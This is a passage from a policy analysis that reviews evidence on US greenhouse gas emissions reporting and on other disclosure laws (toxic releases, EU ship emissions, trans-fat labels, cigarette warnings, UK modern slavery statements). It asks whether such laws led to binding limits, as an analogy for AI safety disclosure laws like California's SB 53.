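The rule applies mainly to sites that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, roughly what 2,200 homes emit through their energy use. This unit counts methane and other gases by how much they warm the planet. Suppliers of fossil fuels and industrial gases also report, as do sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. About 8,200 sites and suppliers submit data each year, according to the Federal Register (2026). In 2010, the sites covered accounted for roughly half of all US emissions.

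EPA prescribes how to calculate emissions and often requires separate figures for each boiler, furnace or process. Companies must continuously measure emissions from the largest combustion units, using equipment that costs $25,000 to $75,000. They certify their own reports without an outside audit, though the agency runs electronic checks and questions companies about irregular figures. EPA can fine a company tens of thousands of dollars a day for failing to report or falsifying a report, but Tomar wrote in 2023 that it had not yet taken any enforcement action.

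The program's data are much easier to compare than the information disclosed under SB 53. Anyone can compare the emissions of two cement plants, because both had to follow EPA's methods, whereas each AI developer chooses its own tests. If emissions reporting changed companies' conduct only a little, there is less reason to expect a large effect from AI safety frameworks.

Sites began measuring emissions in 2010 and sent in their first reports in 2011, but EPA did not publish the data until January 2012. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

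### What happened after publication

Tomar compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had been reporting to their own government since 2004. His difference-in-differences design subtracts the change at the Canadian sites from the change at the American sites, which cancels out influences common to both countries, such as a fall in demand. He left out power plants, which already faced detailed reporting requirements, and sites in California, which has stricter environmental rules.

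From 2010–2011 to 2012–2013, emissions at American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian ones. Companies do not seem to have moved production abroad to achieve this, since the reductions were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are hard to ship. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, which suggests that the sites did not simply produce less. However, this estimate lost statistical significance when Tomar added all his control variables. American companies also increased their capital spending relative to Canadian ones.

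Companies had no legal duty to cut emissions, so Tomar looked for the reasons they did. His main explanation is benchmarking, in which managers use rivals' published figures to judge their own sites. The manager of a cement plant may know roughly how much cement a local competitor makes. Once EPA publishes the competitor's emissions, the manager can estimate which plant burns more fuel per ton of cement.

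Several findings support this explanation. After publication, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 percent. Sites that looked worse than their peers in the published data later cut more, and this pattern appeared only when Tomar used figures that were already public at the time. Companies that often looked up rivals' financial information also made larger cuts.

The effect was also larger at sites whose senators favored climate action, and at sites whose owners were connected to their House representative through campaign contributions. Tomar infers that managers were worried about future legislation. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

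This fits the economic model described earlier, in which companies restrain themselves to make a strict law less likely. It also means the disclosure rule may have worked partly because a limit seemed possible. If so, a disclosure law should change companies' behavior less when everyone expects no stricter law to follow.

Tomar also estimated the sites' emissions in 2008 and 2009, before the program began. He found no significant change when the sites started measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to EPA. Emissions fell only after the data were published. California's incident reports and its summaries of risk from internal use go only to the state, so by analogy they may do little to change developers' conduct unless officials act on them. Developers' published transparency reports have a better chance of changing it, provided that other developers can compare them with their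 own.

### Power plants above and below the line

Yang, Muller and Liang studied power plants, which Tomar left out. Plants of all sizes were already reporting to the government in a less visible format, so the study tested the effect of making existing information prominent. It compared plants above the 25,000-ton threshold with smaller plants that did not have to report to the new program.

Their working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that reporting plants cut their emission rate, the carbon dioxide released per megawatt-hour of electricity, by 7 percent. Publicly traded companies' plants cut theirs by 10 percent, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers attribute this to pressure from shareholders, which Tomar did not find in other industries.

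Companies that owned plants on both sides of the threshold appear to have shifted production to their small plants, where emission rates rose by 25 to 56 percent. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues report that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

Because of the shifting, the 7 percent figure may overstate how much the reporting plants improved. The small plants were the comparison group, so if the program made some of them dirtier, the measured effect would be larger than the improvement at the reporting plants. For example, a 4 percent improvement at reporting plants and a 3 percent deterioration at the others would look like an effect of about 7 percent.

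On the other hand, shifting production can hide only a limited amount of emissions. A plant below the threshold emits less than 25,000 tons a year, while a 7 percent cut at a plant emitting a million tons is 70,000 tons. The finding of no reduction at company level may therefore reflect companies with many plants near the threshold more than the industry's total emissions.

Muller (2024) concludes in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* that policymakers should make reporting rules as broad as possible. AI disclosure laws have a similar weak point just below their computing threshold.

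### Whole companies

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Under Pressure*, compared US companies that owned reporting sites with US companies that owned none, using data on 1,454 companies from 2007 to 2016. They counted each company's direct emissions worldwide, so moving production to a small plant or a foreign one would not affect the total.

Affected companies improved their carbon intensity, meaning emissions per dollar of assets, by about 18.5 percent more than unaffected companies did. But their total emissions fell less than those of unaffected companies, which fell by 43.3 percent on average. Bauckloh and colleagues report a fall of 14.6 percent at affected companies, but they got that figure by adding percentages that can't be added directly. Combining their estimates correctly gives a fall of about 27 percent, which narrows the gap but doesn't change their conclusion.

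| | Tomar | Yang and colleagues | Bauckloh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Emissions from industrial sites | Power plants' emissions per megawatt-hour | Companies' direct emissions worldwide |
| Comparison group | Canadian sites | Plants below 25,000 tons | US companies without reporting sites |
| Years | 2010–2013 | 2004–2018 | 2007–2016 |
| Start of the effect | Publication in 2012 | Start of the program in 2010 | Start of the program in 2010 |
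| Result | Down 7.9 percent | Down 7 percent at plants, no reduction at company level | Intensity improved by 18.5 percent, total emissions fell less than elsewhere |

The studies differ partly because they measure different things. If a company's assets grow from 100 to 130 while its emissions rise from 100 to 106, its emissions intensity falls by 18.5 percent even though it emits more. A company can also improve the sites in EPA's database while its other sites get worse, which an analysis of reporting sites alone would miss. Bauckloh and colleagues make this objection to an earlier version of Tomar's paper. His test for moves abroad answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the shift to small domestic plants that Yang and colleagues found.

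The comparison groups also vary in quality. Canadian factories are fairly similar to American ones, but the unaffected companies in the study by Bauckloh and colleagues include many retailers, health care companies and technology companies. The median unaffected company emitted about 40,000 tons a year, compared with nearly a million for the median affected company. Cutting emissions by a large percentage is a different task for companies that emit so little, although the results were similar when the researchers looked only at high-emission industries. Many of the emissions figures are estimates from a data provider, because companies often did not publish their own.

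Publication probably made the reporting sites several percent cleaner, but the effect on whole companies was smaller and may have been zero. This partly contradicts the critics' premise that companies can meet a disclosure duty and carry on as before. Even the largest estimated effect, however, is far too small to stop climate change.

An improvement of that size could do more or less good in AI than it did for emissions. Each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a small cut prevents a small part of the harm. In AI, a single release of a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe even if the average developer had become more careful. Tomar's finding that sites became more like the cleaner sites in their industry is more encouraging, since the least careful AI developer may matter most. But AI developers might instead relax their safeguards after learning that their rivals have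 weaker ones, because safeguards can delay a release, while burning less fuel often saves money.

### Did reporting take the place of a cap?

In June 2009, after EPA proposed its reporting rule but before it issued the final version, the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits. The Senate never voted on it. The prospects for a carbon price faded during 2009 and 2010, but the reporting rule remained in place.

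Critics of transparency-first laws warn about this outcome, but the timing alone does not show that the weaker measure caused it. Tomar lists explanations others have offered for the failure to price emissions: high unemployment after the recession, lobbying by large emitters, growing partisanship over climate policy, and the Obama administration's turn toward health care, financial regulation and energy independence. The reporting rule is not on the list. That is weak evidence that the rule was not a cause, because he mentions the subject only in passing, but each of the listed causes would have threatened the bill even without a reporting rule.

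None of the three emissions studies tested whether reporting displaced a cap. To show that it did, a researcher would need evidence such as senators who were willing to support a cap until the reporting rule gave them a reason to wait, or advocates who moved from the campaign for a cap to work on the rule. The available facts point the other way for most of the critics' mechanisms:

- *Attention*. Environmental advocates sent only seven letters about the largest category of emissions, so they do not seem to have put much of their effort into the rule. EPA staff wrote it, while the cap depended on senators.
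- *Reassurance*. The first data appeared in January 2012, long after the bill had failed, so reports could not have reassured senators who were deciding on it. Bauckloh and colleagues also cite surveys in which 75 percent of Americans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, a share that had not changed significantly since 2010.
- *Legal closure*. The reporting rule did not prevent EPA or the states from setting limits, and both did so.

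These facts do not rule out the possibility that the program reassured people. Senators may have felt less urgency because they knew that EPA was working on the problem. The surveys do not rule out an effect on the public either, because the United States had a reporting rule throughout the period and nobody knows what support would have been without it.

The critics' requirement that a limit had a real chance of becoming law is easier to meet here than in California, because a bill that passes one chamber of Congress clearly has some chance. But Congress ordered the reporting rule in 2007, when President George W. Bush opposed mandatory caps, so legislators were not then giving up a cap they could have enacted.

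The case also does not support the hope that evidence will lead to limits. Since 2012, legislators have had detailed, public data on roughly half of the country's emissions, but they have not passed a cap. In the terms Pahle and colleagues use for policy sequencing, the program removed one obstacle, the lack of data, but the most restrictive one was a shortage of votes in the Senate.

### Limits under older authority

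Limits on greenhouse gases followed the reporting rule, but EPA's authority to set them came from other parts of the law. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled in Massachusetts v. EPA that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009, EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding became the basis for limits on cars and trucks starting with model year 2012, as National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) explains. Neither the ruling nor the finding depended on reports from industrial sites, which EPA had not yet received.

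The limits on power plants relied on another section of the Act. The Obama administration issued the Clean Power Plan in 2015, the first Trump administration replaced it with a weaker rule in 2019, and the Biden administration issued new standards in 2024. Courts rejected the first two, and the main deadlines in the third were in 2030 and 2032, so none of the three forced an existing plant to cut its emissions. EPA's 2015 standards for new plants did apply. Power plants already reported their emissions before 2010, so even the data for these limits did not have to come from the new program.

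Pahle and colleagues would not count this as a sequence, because the reporting rule did not remove the obstacles to these limits. EPA also already had a broad statute under which it could act when Congress would not, and a court had confirmed that the statute covered greenhouse gases. No federal agency has a comparable general power over frontier AI models, so supporters of a limit on releases would need a new law.

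### The methane charge

Congress came closest to building a stricter measure on the program in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act created a charge on methane from large oil and gas facilities. Companies would owe the charge on emissions above certain levels, based on what they reported under subpart W, the program's section on oil and gas. The rate started at $900 a ton for 2024 and rose to $1,500 by 2026. A company could still emit as much as it liked if it paid, so the charge was not a binding limit, but it put a price on emissions that companies had previously only had to report.

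The charge is the best evidence from the program that records can support stricter measures, because Congress could use categories, methods and reporting systems that EPA had spent more than a decade developing. It is weaker evidence that reporting made Congress willing to act, since Democrats passed the law without Republican votes while narrowly controlling both chambers. Without the program, the same majority might have ordered companies to start measuring and postponed the charge. The program probably made the charge faster and easier to design.

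Attaching a charge to reported emissions also gave companies a stronger reason to fight over how to measure them. In 2024, EPA revised subpart W to fill gaps in the data. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), an investigation for the climate news site DeSmog, uses government records to show how the industry tried to weaken the methane rules while publicly asking EPA to keep the overall program. According to the investigation, an energy analyst told a private trade group meeting in 2023 that the revised rule would be a "major PR headache". In 2025, an industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, while another later put the increase at roughly 16 percent. The publicity evidently worried companies even apart from the charge they would have had to pay.

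The charge did not last long enough to show whether it would cut emissions. In March 2025, after Republicans had won control of Congress and the presidency, Congress overturned EPA's rule for collecting it, and companies did not have to file, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. A budget law passed that July kept the charge but delayed its first year from 2024 to 2034.

The methane charge suggests that a legislature with the votes could turn an AI disclosure duty into a stricter rule fairly quickly, if the reports contain numbers that the rule can use. SB 53's reports mostly would not serve this purpose because they follow no common method.

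### The repeals of 2026

On February 12, 2026, EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse gas limits for highway vehicles (EPA, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The repeal also ended manufacturers' duties to measure and report those emissions. On September 14, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of the 2024 limits on power plants and proposed to remove all their remaining greenhouse gas standards. Some efficiency standards for new gas turbines and the 2015 standards for new plants remained in force for the time being, according to a law firm's account in the National Law Review (2026). Environmental groups sued within hours of the rule's publication.

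In September 2025, EPA also proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting requirements. The proposal would remove them for 46 categories of sites and suspend them until 2034 for most of the oil and gas industry. The agency received more than 50,000 comments and had not made a final decision by late October 2026.

EPA has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to March 10, 2027. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026), the agency wanted more time to consider the comments, and its electronic reporting system was not ready. EPA has also lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025 and reorganized the office that runs the program. On October 22, 2026, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project challenged the second extension in court.

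The program has defenders that the limits lacked. Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked EPA to withdraw the proposal because of its effects on investment in carbon capture and on energy exports. Companies told the agency that they use the data to meet foreign legal requirements and to show that American products have low carbon intensity, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). At least nine state reporting programs also draw on the federal rules. California's supports the state's cap on emissions, although the state had decided to regulate greenhouse gases before the federal program existed.

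This support is consistent with one part of the defenders' case, that companies may come to value a rule once they have built systems to comply with it. But there is no sign that the same companies became more willing to accept limits. Oil and gas companies' efforts to weaken subpart W suggest that they value reporting most when it costs them little.

The federal limits were also easier to attack because they cost more. EPA, which wanted to repeal the power plant standards, estimates that doing so will save up to $310 billion. The reporting program imposes much smaller costs on thousands of companies, some of which benefit from it. Its survival so far shows that a disclosure duty can outlast limits. But the vehicle and power plant limits were agency rules, which a new administration can repeal without a vote in Congress, so the program's survival is weak evidence of whether a cap enacted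 by Congress in 2010 would also have lasted.

EPA argues that collecting some of the emissions data serves no statutory purpose, which shows a risk in treating disclosure as preparation for limits. If a government justifies a reporting duty mainly as a way to help write future rules, a later government that doesn't want those rules can argue that it no longer needs the reports. A disclosure law with purposes of its own, such as informing customers, insurers or local officials, would be harder to attack in this way.

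Because the reporting deadline was postponed, the 2025 figures will probably not appear before October 2027, about a year late. EPA usually publishes the data seven to eight months after the deadline. If Tomar is right that emissions fall because companies can see each other's published figures, each postponement weakens the program's effect on emissions, even though the law still requires companies to report.

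## Reporting rules that led to limits, and reporting rules that did not

Congress never passed a cap to go with the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, but governments did adopt binding rules after some other disclosure laws. This happened after the United States made factories report toxic releases and made food companies label trans fat, and after the European Union made shipping companies report carbon dioxide. Congress required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965, and Britain has required large companies to make statements on forced labor since 2015, in both cases where a stricter rule might have been adopted instead. The disclosure rules may not explain these outcomes, because the limits that followed may have had other causes and the limits that were never adopted may never have had a chance.

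### Toxic releases and the Clean Air Act

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Less than two years later, Congress required American factories to tell the public which toxic chemicals they released. Industry and President Reagan's EPA strongly opposed the provision, according to MapCruzin, a website on environmental data. *Regulation through Revelation* (2005), a history of the program, recounts that Reagan signed the law on October 17, 1986, and that manufacturers had until July 1988 to report their 1987 releases.

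The resulting register, the Toxics Release Inventory, first covered manufacturing plants that had at least ten full-time employees and used more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. Each plant reported how many pounds of each chemical it released into air, water and land.

EPA (1989) published the first national totals that April. Factories had put 2.7 billion pounds of the listed chemicals into the air in one year. Critics used the agency's computer summary of the same reports to argue that its program for toxic air pollutants had failed. In November 1990, Congress rewrote that program in the Clean Air Act amendments.

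According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, the agency had regulated only seven toxic air pollutants in the program's history, and the new law required companies to reduce emissions of 189. A plant that emitted 10 tons a year of one pollutant, or 25 tons of any combination, counted as a major source. EPA had to set standards for 40 categories of sources within two years and for the rest within ten, based on the best controls already in use in each industry. Eight years after a standard took effect, the agency had to check whether the remaining risk called for a stricter one.

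The best evidence that disclosure helped is that EPA, in its summary, uses the 2.7 billion figure to explain why the country needed the law and attributes the figure to the reporting rule. The law's thresholds also use the same kind of measurement as the reports, a weight per plant per year.

Another explanation is that the law would have passed without the inventory. Congress had fought over the Clean Air Act throughout the 1980s, mainly about acid rain. Two obstacles disappeared in early 1989, before EPA published its totals. George H. W. Bush, who had promised to act on clean air, succeeded Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine replaced Robert Byrd, from the coal state of West Virginia, as Senate majority leader. Air toxics took up one section of a much larger law, and the inventory probably did more to strengthen that section than to get the law passed.

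The data were also a poor guide to how strict the limits should be, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. EPA's summary gives two estimates of the yearly cancer deaths from the same 2.7 billion pounds, 1,000 to 3,000 in one paragraph and 300 to 1,500 in the next. Congress avoided the problem by basing the standards on available technology. According to Brookings, the reporting rule did not cover vehicles or small businesses, the largest sources of toxic air pollution, but the 1990 law let EPA regulate small sources such as dry cleaners.

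### Ships' emissions

The EU's rule on ships is the only one of the five that legislators openly described as the start of something stricter. The European Parliament's *Monitoring, reporting and verification of carbon dioxide emissions from maritime transport* describes the 2015 regulation as the "first step of a staged approach" to bringing ships into the EU's climate commitments. Since 2018, companies have had to report the yearly carbon dioxide emissions of ships above 5,000 gross tonnage that call at European ports, and accredited independent verifiers check the figures, according to *MRV Regulation*, a page from the EU's maritime safety agency.

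Shipping associations objected. MarineLink reports that they wanted the EU to wait for the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, which was negotiating a global system for collecting the same data. Carbon Pulse's *EU passes shipping MRV bill as pressure mounts for sector-wide CO2 targets* (2015) describes growing calls from others to treat the rule as a "stepping stone" to targets.

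The stricter rule extended the EU's emissions trading system to ships. The system has capped emissions from power plants and factories since 2005 by limiting the number of allowances, and companies must hand in one allowance for each ton they emit. A shipping company can buy more allowances, so the cap limits the combined emissions of all the covered industries rather than those of any one company. In July 2021, the European Commission proposed adding ships by changing the trading law and adjusting the 2015 reporting rule (Wissner and Cames, 2022). The EU adopted the change in May 2023, and shipping companies have owed allowances for their emissions since January 2024.

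The reporting rule had a direct role here. The same yearly reports, covering the same ships and checked by the same verifiers, now determine how many allowances a company owes. The rule also gave legislators an occasion to ask for more. When the Commission proposed a modest revision, the European Parliament voted in 2020 to add a 40 percent cut in emissions per unit of transport work by 2030 and to include ships in the trading system. Jutta Paulus, who led the file in Parliament, said that "statistics alone do not save a single gram of greenhouse gas", according to Ship Technology. Parliament's amendments did not become law in that form, but the Commission's own proposal followed ten months later.

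The EU's limit on shipping emissions may have come from politics rather than from the reporting rule. Ursula von der Leyen promised to act on shipping emissions when she became Commission president in 2019, as the campaign group Transport & Environment notes, and the proposal was part of a large climate package. The EU might also have managed without a separate reporting stage. A single law, adopted in 2008, brought airlines into the trading system, with monitoring from 2010 and allowances owed for emissions from 2012 on. By that standard, the staged approach delayed the limit on ships, which arrived almost nine years after the reporting rule. But foreign governments protested so strongly against the airline rule that the EU soon exempted most flights to and from other continents. A slower start may have made the shipping rule easier to defend abroad.

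### Trans fat

Industrial trans fat comes mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, which food companies used because they are cheap and keep well. The fat raises the risk of heart disease. In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule requiring companies to list grams of trans fat per serving on nutrition labels, starting in 2006.

This rule created no national register, but shoppers and competitors could read the amount of trans fat on the package, and a company that did not want to print a high number could change its recipe. The FDA estimated that Americans ate about 78 percent less trans fat in 2012 than in 2003 and credited the labels and new recipes with much of the decline, according to Mondaq. The labels did not show all trans fat, because companies could round anything under half a gram per serving down to zero.

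FDA announced in November 2013 that it no longer considered partially hydrogenated oils "generally recognized as safe", and made the decision final in June 2015. Companies may use ingredients in that category without FDA's approval but need approval for any others, so the decision made most uses of the oils illegal without a vote in Congress. Companies had until June 18, 2018, to remove the oils or obtain permission, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *FDA Announces Final Determination that Partially Hydrogenated Oils are Not GRAS*. FDA later turned down a food industry petition to approve some uses.

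The legal basis for the ban was medical evidence and expert panel findings, not the labels. FDA (2015) could have relied on that evidence without knowing what was in any particular brand of cookies. The labels probably made the ban easier to adopt. Most of the trans fat was gone by 2015, so companies had less to lose, and those that had already changed their recipes had no reason to defend competitors that hadn't. Pahle and colleagues found the same process in German solar power.

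Labeling was not the only pressure for change, however. The consumer group CSPI, in *FDA: Artificial trans fat not safe for use in food*, also credits lawsuits and local bans. It says that New York City's ban on artificial trans fat in restaurants showed the industry and federal regulators how easily cooks could replace the oils. Another law firm, Mintz (2015), points to petitions that asked FDA to act. Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied trans fat for decades, filed one in 2009. He sued the agency in August 2013 because it had not answered him, and the preliminary decision came three months later. Denmark had limited industrial trans fat in 2003 without a labeling stage.

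The Danish limit shows that the labels were not necessary, but it does not show that FDA would have acted without them. American companies used the oils in thousands of products, and a ban in 2003 would have forced them to change all of those products at once. The most plausible reading is that the labels reduced the resistance, and the cities and the petitioners supplied the pressure.

### The warning on cigarette packs

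In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Cigarette makers lobbied Congress in the months before the rule was due to start in January 1965, and Congress overruled part of it, according to EBSCO.

The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965 required every pack to carry the sentence "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health" and prohibited any other health warning on packs. It also stopped the commission, the states and local governments from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, an online archive. The House had wanted to permanently bar the commission from acting on advertisements, according to the University of Delaware Library.

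In 1965 the act displaced a stronger warning. The commission had not proposed to restrict cigarette sales, so the case is good evidence that a weak disclosure law can block a better one, but weaker evidence that it can block a limit.

In a History.com article by Jordan Friedman, historian Sarah Milov calls preemption by Congress the tobacco industry's "overall strategy", since the companies had more friends there than in the agencies. Allan Brandt, also a historian, agrees that the rules were "very weak" but thinks they also showed that the political system could regulate a large and powerful industry.

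Later events give both of them some support. The ban on advertising warnings had an end date, so Congress had to revisit the subject in 1969. The act also required the commission to report to Congress every year and recommend legislation, according to the CDC. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television starting in January 1971, which put a binding limit on what companies could do, though not on the product.

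The main reason was probably a 1967 ruling, not the warning label. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, required stations carrying cigarette advertisements to also give time to anti-smoking messages. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968, finding that the 1965 act did not prevent it, so advocates could still work through the commission. The free messages hurt sales, which made it easier for the companies to give up broadcast advertising.

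The companies also used the warning in court. They argued that smokers had read the pack and accepted the risk, and that federal law barred state courts from requiring a better warning. In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1965 wording stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring other warnings but did not stop smokers from suing for damages. Congress had broadened that wording in the 1969 law, however, and the new version blocked claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, though not claims of fraud. The 1969 law also banned cigarette advertising on television, so a law that imposes a limit can restrict lawsuits, as a disclosure law can.

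No federal agency had clear power over cigarettes themselves until 2009, when Congress gave it to the FDA, more than four decades after the danger became public knowledge.

### Forced labor: Britain's statements and France's duty

The UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015 is the case where scholars have argued most directly that a disclosure rule replaced a limit. Its section on supply chains requires any company that does business in the UK and has yearly revenue of at least £36 million to publish a statement on what it has done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its operations and suppliers. The board must approve the statement, and a director must sign it. A company that has done nothing can comply by saying so. If a company publishes no statement, a minister can ask a court to order one, but the act sets no fine.

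LeBaron and Rühmkorf (2019), in *The domestic politics of corporate accountability legislation*, examined 157 statements of evidence to Parliament and interviewed 20 people involved. They found that the government had considered three models:

1. Criminal liability, copied from the Bribery Act of 2010. A company would commit an offense if a supplier or other associate used forced labor, unless it could prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Fines would have no upper limit.
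2. A new heading in the annual report that company law already required, with directors liable for statements they knew to be false.
3. A separate statement, copied from a California law on supply chains.

A parliamentary committee preferred the second, and the government chose the third. LeBaron and Rühmkorf credit that choice to a "transparency coalition" of multinational companies that included IKEA and Amazon. Its organizer, David Arkless, told them in 2012 that his group had taken the California act and rewritten it for Britain. Many of these companies already had to comply in California, so a British copy would cost them little. It would also put the same burden on their smaller competitors and spare the multinationals criminal liability for what happened in factories overseas. The coalition sought out charities too, and Anti-Slavery International and others endorsed disclosure as a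 reasonable first step while continuing to ask for more. Their support gave the companies' proposal credibility with the government.

LeBaron and Rühmkorf support the argument by comparing the forced-labor rules with the Bribery Act, which Parliament considered a few years earlier. Business groups criticized the proposed bribery offense but offered no alternative, and the final version was stricter than the draft. Companies had more success opposing the forced-labor rules, when they had a substitute to offer.

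LeBaron and Rühmkorf call their single case an initial test of plausibility, and they accept that ideology and small enforcement budgets also shaped the Modern Slavery Act. A Conservative-led coalition passed that act, while a Labour government passed the Bribery Act, but they doubt that this explains the difference between the two, since Labour was also friendly to business. Arkless was describing his own lobbying plan two years before the bill, and lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

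The sequence of drafts is a more serious problem for the displacement argument. In the summer of 2014, the government presented a bill with no section on supply chains, which pleased British manufacturers and trade associations that opposed any new duty. The multinational companies then campaigned publicly to put disclosure back. By that stage, the realistic alternative to a weak rule may have been no rule, as defenders of SB 53 say of California in 2025. The displacement argument therefore depends on whether criminal liability had a real chance earlier. One member of the committee told LeBaron and Rühmkorf that the choice among the three models had been open.

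France went further with its duty of vigilance law of March 2017, which applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, according to *The French Law on Duty of Care* (2017), written by people from groups that campaigned for the law. A company must draw up, publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment by its subsidiaries and regular suppliers. A court can order it to comply and charge it for each day of delay, and victims can sue for damages if the company's failure caused the harm. The Constitutional Council struck out fines of up to €10 million and €30 million because it found terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" too vague to punish anyone for breaking, though clear enough for damages claims.

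Evans (2019), in *Overcoming the Global Despondency Trap*, draws on interviews with about 140 campaigners, politicians and businesspeople across Europe to explain why France acted first. She argues that campaigners' expectations shape what they ask for. Activists in most countries had never seen a strict law pass, so they put their effort into weaker measures, which kept strict laws rare. She calls this a despondency trap. British campaigners expected little and praised the Modern Slavery Act. Their praise helped Theresa May, prime minister from 2016, claim that Britain was leading the fight.

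French campaigners had more reason for hope. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, and rescuers found labels from French brands in the rubble. The French public distrusted multinational companies and expected the state to intervene, and the Socialists held power. The campaigners were also lucky that the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, resigned in August 2016 to run for president. He had shown no interest in the bill, but his successor, Michel Sapin, revived it. Parliament adopted it less than a week before closing for elections.

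Evans's account supports the critics' claims about attention and reassurance, since she found activists who spent their time on weak measures and lent them legitimacy. But it reverses part of the critics' causal story, because in her account low hopes come before the weak law. French history also complicates the contrast with Britain, because France had a longer record of disclosure than Britain when it adopted a binding duty. It had required some companies to report on social matters since 1977 and extended those duties in 2001 and 2010. The Modern Slavery Act may have taken the place of a limit in Britain, but it helped French campaigners win one, because they cited it to reassure politicians that other countries were regulating too.

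The French law raised hopes elsewhere, and activists in Britain and other countries began campaigning for a similar duty in 2018 and 2019. The British government had rejected a parliamentary committee's call for company liability in 2017, and no such duty had passed by 2019.

### Comparing the five

| Disclosure rule | What it produced | Binding rule that followed | Evidence that disclosure helped | Evidence that it did not, or that it hindered |
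|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory, US, 1986 | Pounds of each chemical released by each plant | Standards for 189 air pollutants, 1990 law | EPA justified the law with the reported total | New leaders in the White House and Senate; standards based on technology |
| Ship emissions, EU, 2015 | Verified tons of carbon dioxide per ship | Emissions trading, from 2024 | Same reports now determine what companies owe | Political promises in 2019; airlines had no separate reporting stage |
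| Trans-fat labels, US, 2003 | Grams per serving on each package | End of most uses, decided 2015 | Use fell about 78 percent first, so a ban cost less | Medical evidence, city bans, petitions and a lawsuit |
| Cigarette warning, US, 1965 | No company data | Broadcast advertising ban, 1971; no clear power over the product until 2009 | Yearly reports and an expiry date brought Congress back | Barred stronger warnings; blocked some lawsuits after 1969 |
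| Modern Slavery Act statements, UK, 2015 | A text that each company writes itself | None by 2019; France adopted a duty in 2017 | French campaigners cited it as a precedent | Companies promoted it over criminal liability |

In the third column's favorable cases, unlike the others, companies had to report a quantity. A legislature can turn "tons per year" into a threshold or a price per ton with little extra work, but it cannot do that with a warning that is the same on every pack or a statement in a company's own words. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are closer to the British statements than to the ship reports.

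But the quantity may not have caused the limits. Some problems are easy to count, which makes them easier both to report and to limit, whichever a government does first. The French law also has no numerical limit. It requires companies to take reasonable measures and leaves judges to decide, after harm has occurred, whether they did. New York's original ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" worked in a similar way. The French fines, however, failed because they were too vague.

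Existing power to act mattered most for trans fat and ships. FDA needed only to change its view of an ingredient, and the EU could add ships to a cap that was already working. EPA had the power to regulate toxic air pollutants for two decades but regulated only seven, so Congress had to set deadlines. The Federal Trade Commission believed in 1964 that it could require cigarette warnings, but Congress took part of that power away. Britain had no authority that could punish a company for forced labor at a foreign supplier, and American officials are in a similar position with frontier AI.

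Of the five regimes, only the cigarette act had a clause barring stronger rules. As critics of such clauses would expect, it held back at least warnings and lawsuits. FDA's trans-fat labeling rule left cities free to ban trans fat in restaurants, and their experience answered the objection that cooks could not do without it. A federal AI law that displaced state rules would end experiments of that kind. But leaving out such a clause does not guarantee progress. The British act did not bar stronger rules, yet no stricter duty had followed by 2019.

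Whether a reporting rule led to limits seems to depend more on whether companies promoted disclosure as the alternative to something stricter than on whether they wanted uniform rules. Factories and shipping companies opposed their reporting rules, and limits followed. The British clause came from companies that would have faced criminal liability under the strictest model. Companies wanted uniformity in both kinds of case. Cigarette makers preferred one mild federal warning to a range of state ones, and multinational companies wanted Britain to copy California. Shipping companies also wanted a single global rule, but the EU went ahead with its own.

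For AI, this means that what companies do after a disclosure law passes is more informative than their support for it. Anthropic's later support for the stricter Massachusetts bill sets it apart from the British coalition, which worked to prevent criminal liability. OpenAI's support for a narrower version is harder to interpret, since it could be a real step beyond disclosure or an attempt to replace a stronger measure with a weaker one.

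### Why three out of five is not a rate

The 60 percent rate among these five regimes is not a reliable estimate of how often disclosure laws lead to limits, because the five are well known partly for how they turned out, and historians rarely write about disclosure laws that changed nothing. LeBaron and Rühmkorf cite a count of 55 national laws since 2009 that require companies to disclose information about labor in their supply chains. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to follow all of them for the same number of years and compare those countries with similar ones that passed no such law.

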